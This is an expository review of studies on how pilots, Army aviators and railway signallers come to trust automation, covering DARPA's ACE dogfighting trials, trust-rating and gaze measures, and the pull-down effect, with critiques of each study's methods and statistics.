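The company SoarTech led the trust research in ACE's first phase, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. The researchers wanted to correct a pilot's trust during a fight, which required them to define when it was wrong. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, uses a definition from the researchers Okamura and Yamada, which compares three probabilities:

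- P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by flying manually.
- P_auto is the chance that the agent would succeed.
- P_trust is the pilot's estimate of P_auto.

A pilot over-trusts the agent if P_trust > P_man > P_auto, and under-trusts it if P_trust < P_man < P_auto. Here are three invented examples.

| P_man | P_auto | P_trust | Pilot's likely choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 80% | Let the agent fly | Over-trust |
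| 60% | 70% | 80% | Let the agent fly | Neither |
| 60% | 70% | 50% | Fly manually | Under-trust |

The pilot in the middle row overestimates the agent but still makes the right choice. The definition therefore covers errors that lead to a bad decision, but not smaller calibration errors. It also classifies the first two pilots differently, even though they think and act alike, because only one of them has a good agent.

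SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit in which an agent flew the dogfight while the pilot, who could take over at any time, was busy with other tasks. The headset showed three cues:

- A situation indicator showed whether the agent considered itself on the offensive, on the defensive or in a neutral position.
- A win estimate gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, such as 75%. It came from a separate assessment of how the agent had performed in similar situations.
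- A manoeuvre indicator showed the direction and force of the next turn a few seconds ahead, with an audible warning before violent turns.

Pilots found the situation indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The win estimate was hard to compute and would be useful only if reliable. The manoeuvre indicator was not fully working when the pilots evaluated it. The team expected it to be more useful in a real aircraft, where a sharp turn presses the pilot into the seat.

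Taylor described the findings as early and gave no number of participants or statistics. The findings are opinions about a display, so they don't show whether the cues brought pilots' trust closer to matching the agent's abilities. A cue that only reassured pilots would not do this, because pilots sometimes need to be told to trust the agent less.

### A trust score on the pilot's tablet

Another group, at the training company CAE, developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) to collect trust ratings without stopping the task. Participants rate their trust from 1 to 5 whenever it changes, and a prompt flashes if they have not entered a rating for a while. The latest rating stays on the screen and counts as current until they change it.

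In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023), Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues first tested the score on 28 people in a simulated search for tornado survivors. A computer recommended flight paths for their drones, and participants could accept a recommendation unread, reject it unread or check it first. They were more likely to accept a recommendation unread when their latest trust rating was high. But they checked 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations and accepted only 23 unread, so there were few cases of blind compliance to compare with the ratings. Participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher told them to respond, which may have added to their workload.

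In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) then used the score in an F-16 simulator. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had little or no flying experience. The pilots had flown aircraft including F-16s, F-35s and attack helicopters.

Each participant flew four missions against enemy air defences while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet. In each mission, these aircraft detected five possible targets, some of them decoys, and the tablet showed the system's confidence that each was real. Participants were to treat confidence above 80% as a recommendation to attack, but could check the readings from individual aircraft first. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right. In two missions, they also had to avoid fishing boats that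 turned hostile.

The experimenters controlled whether the confidence scores were accurate. One mission had only good recommendations and another only bad ones. A third began with three good recommendations and ended with two bad ones, while a fourth began with three bad and ended with two good. (A table in the paper gives a different schedule for two of the missions, but the results fit the version in the text.)

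Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in the two that began with bad ones. Participants trusted a reliable agent more, as in the arcade games, but this study used a realistic simulator and had experienced pilots among the participants. Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchored trust, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission. However, the three opening recommendations were a majority of the five, so participants may simply have responded to how often the system was right.

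CONS was not significantly related to how accurately participants identified targets or how often they followed recommendations, although the paper's discussion describes it as related to performance. Scores on a longer trust questionnaire after each mission correlated with both (0.41 for accuracy and 0.48 for following recommendations). Participants had learned how many targets they had identified correctly before they answered this questionnaire, so doing well may have raised their trust. The lack of a clear link between CONS and compliance resembles the gap between stated trust and use among military aviators.

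Scielzo and Lin do not report whether trained pilots responded to bad advice differently from novices, although their experiment could have shown this. They did find that pilots were generally more inclined to trust technology than novices (3.96 against 3.58 on a five-point scale). The pilots were also much older, at 50 on average compared with 33, so the difference may not be due to flying experience.

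Another simulator study suggests that expertise can affect whether distrust spreads from one machine to others. In laboratory experiments, one faulty machine can lower people's trust in the reliable ones around it, which researchers call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an attempt to reproduce this effect with thirteen experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot flew six scenarios while monitoring four uncrewed aircraft, and in four of the scenarios one of these aircraft made errors. The faulty aircraft increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the others.

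The pilots may have been better than laboratory participants at judging each aircraft separately. But the study may have missed a modest effect because its sample was small. It also had no novices in the same simulator for comparison, so the task could explain the result just as well as the pilots' training.

### Gaze, workload and taking control in flight

Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) measured trust in live flight in an experiment with nine pilots and nine scenarios, reported in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. In each scenario, the pilot did a mission management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The task gave the pilot a reason to look away from the flying, which the safety pilots on the X-62A did not have.

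The researchers measured trust in three ways. The simplest was to track disengagements, when the pilot stops the agent from flying. ACE's managers had adapted this measure from self-driving cars, whose developers count the miles driven per disengagement. They used time instead of miles, so a pilot who disengaged the agent three times in 30 minutes would average 10 minutes per disengagement.

Disengagements are too rare to show how trust changes from moment to moment, and a flight without any has no average. The researchers therefore also tracked the pilot's eyes to calculate a cross-check ratio, which reflects how much the pilot checks on the autonomy. Javorsek told Aerospace Testing International that it compares the time a pilot spends looking out of the window with the time spent on the battle management task. For example, a pilot who spent 15 seconds of a minute looking outside and 45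 on the task would have a ratio of 0.33. A higher ratio suggests less trust.

The third sign was mental workload, which the researchers measured continuously during the flight. Workload helps to interpret the other two signs, because a pilot who seldom looks outside may trust the agent or may be too busy to check it. If workload is low, trust is the more likely explanation. Highland and colleagues treated potential signs of trust as a function of all three measures and validated them against traditional questionnaires.

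Each sign can still have other causes. Pilots may look outside because the enemy is close, or disengage the agent because it has made a dangerous mistake. Workload may also depend on the fight itself. In a thesis from the same university, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) examined how workload changes with factors such as the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions.

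Highland and colleagues did not classify the trust they measured as appropriate, excessive or insufficient, leaving that to later work. The definition Taylor used helps explain why this is difficult. Suppose two pilots each look outside for five seconds a minute, have a low workload and never disengage the agent. If one agent is handling its fight well and the other is about to lose, the first pilot's trust is appropriate and the second's is excessive, yet the measurements are identical. Questionnaires can confirm that both pilots trust their agents, but not whether that trust is warranted. To judge that, researchers need to know how well the agent would do in that situation and how well the pilot would do instead.

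In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022) asked six students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School to rate how appropriately an agent behaved in live dogfights. The students' ratings varied with the difficulty of the adversary. They reflect the pilots' perceptions, not the agent's ability, but they suggest that researchers should assess trust separately for each fight, because one average success rate for the agent may not be enough.

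### Guiding the pilot's attention

The latest published trust results from this work appear to be in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a study partly funded by ACE. Pilots must watch the autonomy enough to stay safe without neglecting their other work, so the study tested a new system for calibrating their attention. During live aerial combat manoeuvres, pilots did combat-related tasks other than flying, with and without the system. With it, they performed the tasks better, reported or showed more trust, and had a lower workload.

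The abstract does not give the number of pilots or the size of these effects. The higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated, even though performance on the other tasks improved, because a pilot who stopped watching the agent altogether might also get more of the other work done.

A system that guides attention also makes gaze harder to use as a sign of trust. A pilot who looks outside less often may have come to trust the agent, but may instead only be following the system's prompts. Researchers would need another measure, such as a trust rating or the pilot's response when the agent makes a mistake.

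### Who was flying the aircraft

Aerospace Testing International reports that ACE's early live-flight trust studies used the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer at the University of Iowa. An AI generated the commands, and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out. To the pilot being studied in the back seat, the AI appeared to be flying.

| Flights | Who or what was flying | Evidence about trust |
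|---|---|---|
| ACE trust flights in the L-29 | A safety pilot carrying out the AI's commands | Disengagements, head and eye movements, physiological responses |
| Lyons and colleagues | A human pilot directed by an agent | Ratings of the agent's behaviour |
| Smith and Schnell | Agents "simulated to be in control" | Trust, gaze, workload and task performance |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | The AI, with safety pilots aboard | None reported |
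| VENOM F-16, 2026 | The AI, with a pilot aboard | None reported |

Highland and colleagues write that their agent controlled the aircraft, but their experiment probably also used the L-29 arrangement, since it came from the same laboratory and line of research.

This differs from an ordinary Wizard of Oz study because, at least in the early L-29 flights, real software issued the commands. But a human pilot can smooth out a clumsy command, carry it out late or refuse one that would crash the aircraft. The pilot in the back seat may therefore have experienced safer flying than the software alone would have produced. Anyone who knew that a trained colleague was flying may also have been trusting that colleague as well as the software.

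The danger was real because the pilots were in a manoeuvring jet, where a collision or loss of control could kill them. But the human in the front seat reduced the danger from the agent, which is the danger that matters for trust in it. The X-62A and VENOM flights removed this limitation by giving the software direct control, though humans aboard could still take over.

### The missing comparison

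No published study from this work appears to have measured the same pilots' trust in the same agent in both a simulator and an aircraft. The existing experiments can't replace such a study because they differ in much more than the setting. Taylor's pilots commented on cues in a headset, Scielzo and Lin's participants judged targets in a simulator, and Highland and colleagues' pilots monitored a dogfight in the air. Any difference in trust between these experiments could be due to the task, the agent or the measure.

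DARPA came close to making such a comparison. In January 2023, the Test Pilot School hosted a simulator event to study how well pilots and agents were aligned, and DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in the X-62A later that year. The results of those flights do not seem to have been published, and DARPA did not specify in its announcement whether the same pilots would take part in both.

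Even with the same pilots, gaze could be misleading. Kendall experienced five times the force of gravity in the X-62A, which a simulator on the ground can't reproduce for long. Pilots under such forces may look at a screen less because moving their heads is hard, whether or not they trust the agent. Researchers would need to compare gaze with a measure that means the same thing in both settings. A quick rating like CONS might work if it didn't distract pilots too much.

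The VENOM aircraft could make it easier to compare how pilots rely on AI in live flight and in a simulator. Their pilots can hand control to the AI and take it back with a switch. Researchers could record when pilots let the AI fly the jet, then give the same pilots the same choice in a simulator.

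## Rail signallers and military aviators

The fighter pilots in the air combat experiments had to trust software that was new to them. Parts of the British railway, by contrast, have for decades used an automatic system that does much of the signallers' routine work. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced signallers using this system to control real trains.

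### Working alongside an automatic signaller

Automated Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set a route for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers watch it and step in when it seems about to make a poor choice. They rarely switch ARS off. More often they block it from one section of track or set a route before it can. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict this from experience.

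Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers in 24 sessions, three at each of eight workstations. All the signallers had used ARS for at least five years. Each session ran from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m., so the signallers at a given workstation dealt with almost the same traffic. Every five seconds, a researcher recorded what the signaller was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
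| Monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or reading | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS". Their overall trust was neutral. They all agreed that ARS performs well in normal conditions, but they did not think it copes well with disruption. Although most considered it less competent than themselves, all but one kept it on.

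### Why understanding mattered

Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened most at each workstation with those who intervened least. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they trusted ARS. Time spent intervening therefore distinguished trusting signallers from wary ones to some extent, even when they used the same system. The Missile Command experiment had left open whether time in control could do this.

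The low interveners also agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They found it more predictable, but did not rate its competence significantly higher.

Suppose a late express and a local train are approaching the same junction. A signaller who knows how ARS ranks late trains can predict that it will send the express first, and can let it do so. A colleague who doesn't know may set the route by hand just in case. The two may consider ARS equally competent, but the second signaller intervenes more.

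Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. This conclusion is more compatible with the laboratory results than it seems, because laboratory researchers deliberately vary how well the automation performs, whereas these signallers all used the same system and agreed that it worked well in normal conditions. Its competence could therefore hardly explain why some of them intervened more than others. If ARS had made worse decisions, all of them might have intervened more.

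In other settings, professionals do care about performance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) studied test pilots' trust in a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. According to Balfe and colleagues' summary, the pilots' trust depended on the system's performance and false alarms as well as its transparency.

The railway evidence also comes from a small comparison of eight low interveners with five high interveners. Seven of the 19 statements showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one. But none would remain significant after a standard (Bonferroni) correction for testing so many statements, and the differences in understanding were only slightly clearer than those in predictability. The study therefore supports a link between trust and intervention more strongly than it supports the claim that understanding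 matters most.

The signallers also rated their own understanding, but nobody tested it. The researchers did not judge whether each intervention was a good one, so a signaller who intervened often may have been correcting poor decisions or interfering with good ones. One signaller also intervened very differently on two days at the same workstation, although it was reportedly running smoothly on both.

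Time spent monitoring had no significant link with trust. A modest link could easily go undetected in groups of eight and six people, but the result is still a reason for caution about treating frequent looking as a sign of distrust, because signallers who watch closely may just be doing their job.

### Why laboratory results might not carry over

Balfe and colleagues give four reasons why laboratory studies may not represent real operations. Each could distort an estimate of trust or reliance, though not always in a predictable direction.

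One reason is that most participants are novices. People who are confident in their own ability tend to overlook a system's help, according to *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, so novices who doubt themselves may rely on automation more than professionals would. The same paper cites newer evidence that confident people may be better calibrated. Novices also know too little about the work to judge how a system reaches its decisions, so their trust may depend more on visible successes and failures, which would exaggerate the importance of reliability.

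Participants also use the system only briefly. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes experiments in which people tended to assume that an unfamiliar aid was trustworthy, but used it too little after some experience, even when it performed better than they did. A very short experiment may therefore overestimate trust, and a slightly longer one may underestimate it if participants have seen the aid fail but have not yet learned when it is likely to fail. In the same experiments, participants did not underuse the aid when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own.

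Laboratory incentives are substitutes for real ones, and small prizes can inflate reliance. In the evacuation maze, some players followed a robot out of curiosity even though they distrusted it. A real job can also encourage reliance, because an operator who would have to explain a delay after overriding the system might leave it alone despite having doubts.

The last reason is that laboratory automation is often either on or off. An on-off record would have shown signallers relying on ARS in 23 of the 24 observations, but not that some spent 1% of their time intervening and others 19%. It would have overestimated the reliance of wary signallers. An on-off switch can also lead to underestimates, because someone who distrusts one function has to turn off the others too. This criticism doesn't apply to every game, since Missile Command players could correct the agent's aim without switching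 it off.

These biases matter less when researchers compare conditions than when they estimate how much people rely on a system. Suppose novices follow a good agent's advice 90% of the time and a poor agent's 70%, while professionals follow them 80% and 60% of the time. An experiment with novices would overestimate professionals' reliance by 10 percentage points but correctly estimate the 20-point difference between the agents. It would get the difference wrong only if the gap were different for professionals, for example because they recognised the poor agent's mistakes and followed its advice just 30% of the time.

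Controlled experiments can also identify causes, which the railway observations cannot. Understanding ARS may lead signallers to intervene less, but leaving ARS alone may also give them more chances to learn how it behaves, and trusting it may make them feel that they understand it. In a laboratory, researchers can explain a system to a randomly chosen half of the participants and keep its reliability the same for everyone. Balfe and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining why automation might make mistakes helped people keep trusting and using it.

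Workplace studies can then show whether such an effect matters on the job. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) argues for studying the adoption of military AI where people use it.

### What aviators said and what they did

Ranes and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, ran a controlled laboratory study with 17 active-duty aviators who had flown for an average of 2,188 hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators had to monitor warning lights, answer radio calls, track a moving target and manage fuel, all at once. Automation could take over any of these tasks. It was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

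The aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation before the trials, and the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation after each one. The software recorded three kinds of automation use:

- Delegation was switching the automation on without a prompt.
- Compliance was switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task fell too low.
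- Reliance, in the researchers' narrower sense of the word, was the total time the automation was on.

Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust automation gave higher trust ratings after the trials (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire significantly predicted any of the three kinds of use, and delegation depended much more on the task.

| Task | Delegated (of 68 opportunities, one per aviator per trial) |
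|---|---|
| Managing fuel | 59 (87%) |
| Tracking the target | 51 (75%) |
| Answering radio calls | 25 (37%) |
| Monitoring warning lights | 24 (35%) |

Managing fuel and tracking both need continuous attention, which may be why aviators were keen to hand them over to the automation. Aviators were also more likely to comply with a prompt when their workload was high. Using the automation for an extra 10% of the time was associated with a score about one point higher, but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators were still monitoring the automation.

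They call the mismatch between questionnaire ratings and use of the automation a "belief-behavior gap". Part of it may come from how they measured trust. The Checklist produced one rating for the automation as a whole, but the aviators decided separately whether to hand over each task. An aviator who trusted the automation with fuel but not with the radio might give it a middling rating, then hand over one task and keep the other. The rating would predict neither decision, even though trust had influenced both.

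The sample of 17 people was also small. A correlation between general tendency to trust and use of automation would have had to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The results show that these questionnaires poorly predict what an aviator will do, but they don't show that trust has no influence.

Reliability did not significantly affect use either. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough, but five minutes may also have been too short for them to notice the difference in reliability. Trust ratings could have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers do not report whether the ratings were higher at the 90% level.

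Trust was linked to behaviour among the signallers but not among the aviators. Experience might explain the difference, because the signallers had known ARS for years and the aviators had just learned to use their automation. But both samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

### Choosing when to hand over a task

A companion study at the same laboratory, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, tested whether aviators trust automation more when they can see why it acts or when they control it. The study gave 24 aviators a similar set of tasks and automation that responded to their estimated workload. In two of the four ten-minute sessions, the system suggested handing over a task and the aviator decided. In the other two, it took over tasks and returned them automatically. Half of the sessions also had a panel that showed the workload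 estimate and the thresholds at which the system would act.

The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire, how long the automation was on, and how much the aviators looked at tasks it was doing. When they analysed these measures together, they found a significant effect of who controlled the handover (p = 0.002) but not of the panel (p = 0.098). They concluded that voluntary handovers increase trust.

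This conclusion depends mostly on eye movements during one task. Neither the questionnaire ratings nor the time the automation was on differed significantly between conditions. The only individual measure that did was how much the aviators looked at the fuel task while it was automated, which averaged about 26% with forced handovers and 13% with voluntary ones. But with forced handovers the system could return the task at any moment, so the aviators may have watched the task to be ready, whether or not they trusted the automation.

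The aviators did not report understanding the system any better with the panel, so the experiment can't test Balfe and colleagues' idea that understanding matters. A few minutes with a display of thresholds is also very different from five years of watching ARS make decisions.

Controlling the handovers helped the aviators keep track of what was happening. The researchers paused the sessions to ask questions, such as which tasks had recently been automated. On questions that tested comprehension, the aviators averaged about 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since people are likely to remember which tasks they chose to hand over.

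Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload, and they recommend hiding such information during demanding flights. That recommendation needs stronger evidence, because their published averages suggest that the panel reduced workload. Only two workload measures differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and the score for monitoring warning lights, and both were better when the panel was visible. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly changed.

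### One faulty drone among four

A person who uses several machines must also decide whether a fault in one is a reason to distrust the others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. The driver's trust is "component-specific" if they lose trust only in the cruise control, and "system-wide" if they also lose trust in the car's other automated functions. Researchers looked for this second pattern, the pull-down effect, in fighter pilots.

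Keller and Rice reported this effect in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Geels, Rice and colleagues then tested it in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (2011), using four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Even when given information and feedback about the aids, participants largely treated them as a single system when deciding whether to agree with them.

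The fighter pilots did not show this effect. In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper describe faulty scenarios in which one of four drones lagged behind in formation before correcting itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilots chose one drone to attack a ground target, then rated their trust in the drones.

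Dolan summarises the original paper, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* by Lyons, Mator and colleagues. Of the 24 drones each pilot encountered, four were faulty, 12 were reliable but flew alongside a faulty one, and eight flew in scenarios without errors.

Besides the pilots' expertise, one reason for the result may be that their task was in some ways easier than the gauge task. Their faulty drone made a visible error and then recovered, and someone pointed out the error if they missed it. In the gauge task, the unreliable aids gave wrong advice 30% of the time, and participants had to keep track of which aids to believe.

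The choice of a drone for the attack is also a poor test of the pull-down effect. It can show whether pilots avoid the faulty drone, but a pilot who had lost trust in all four would still have to pick one. An option to cancel the attack or use a crewed aircraft would have made it a better test.

Nor is it always a mistake to trust the other machines less. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model of drone has a software fault. With the fault, each drone of that model would lag on half of its missions, and without it on only 2%. Before seeing any errors, the pilot should expect a given drone to lag with probability

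0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 ≈ 0.07.

After one drone lags, the probability that the model has the fault rises to 0.05 / 0.068 ≈ 0.74. The probability that the next drone of the same model will lag is then

0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.02 ≈ 0.37.

The pilot should now trust that drone much less, even though it has done nothing wrong. A drone with unrelated software should be unaffected.

The experimenters varied whether the four drones were all one type or split evenly between two types, "SNAKE" and "LION", but this made no significant difference. Lyons told Dolan that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the types. The other drones in the simulator were reliable, so pilots who continued to trust them were right. With real drones that share software, the same response could be over-reliance.

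### Expertise without real stakes

Professional participants make an experiment more realistic only if the task uses what they know. Among Ranes and colleagues' aviators, those with more flight hours did not score significantly higher. Two who played video games for 5 to 15 hours a week scored about six points higher than those who played less, but two people are too few to show that gaming helped. The aviators were experts at flying, but they had learned these tasks and the automation that day.

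Expertise also doesn't supply consequences. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation lacks the stakes of real missions.

| Participants | Experience with the system | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Railway signallers | At least five years | Disruption to real trains |
| Army aviators (both studies) | Training on the day | A lower score |
| Fighter pilots with drones | Simulated scenarios | A failed simulated mission |

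The pilots in the live-flight experiments faced real danger, although a human at the controls may have protected them from the software's mistakes. Of the studies in the table, only the railway study combined expertise in the system with real consequences. But 13 of its 24 observations were free of problems, eight had only minor ones, and the researchers excluded two with significant disruption from their comparison of trust and behaviour. The study therefore shows little about how signallers rely on ARS during serious disruption, when they think it performs worst and a bad decision could do the most harm.
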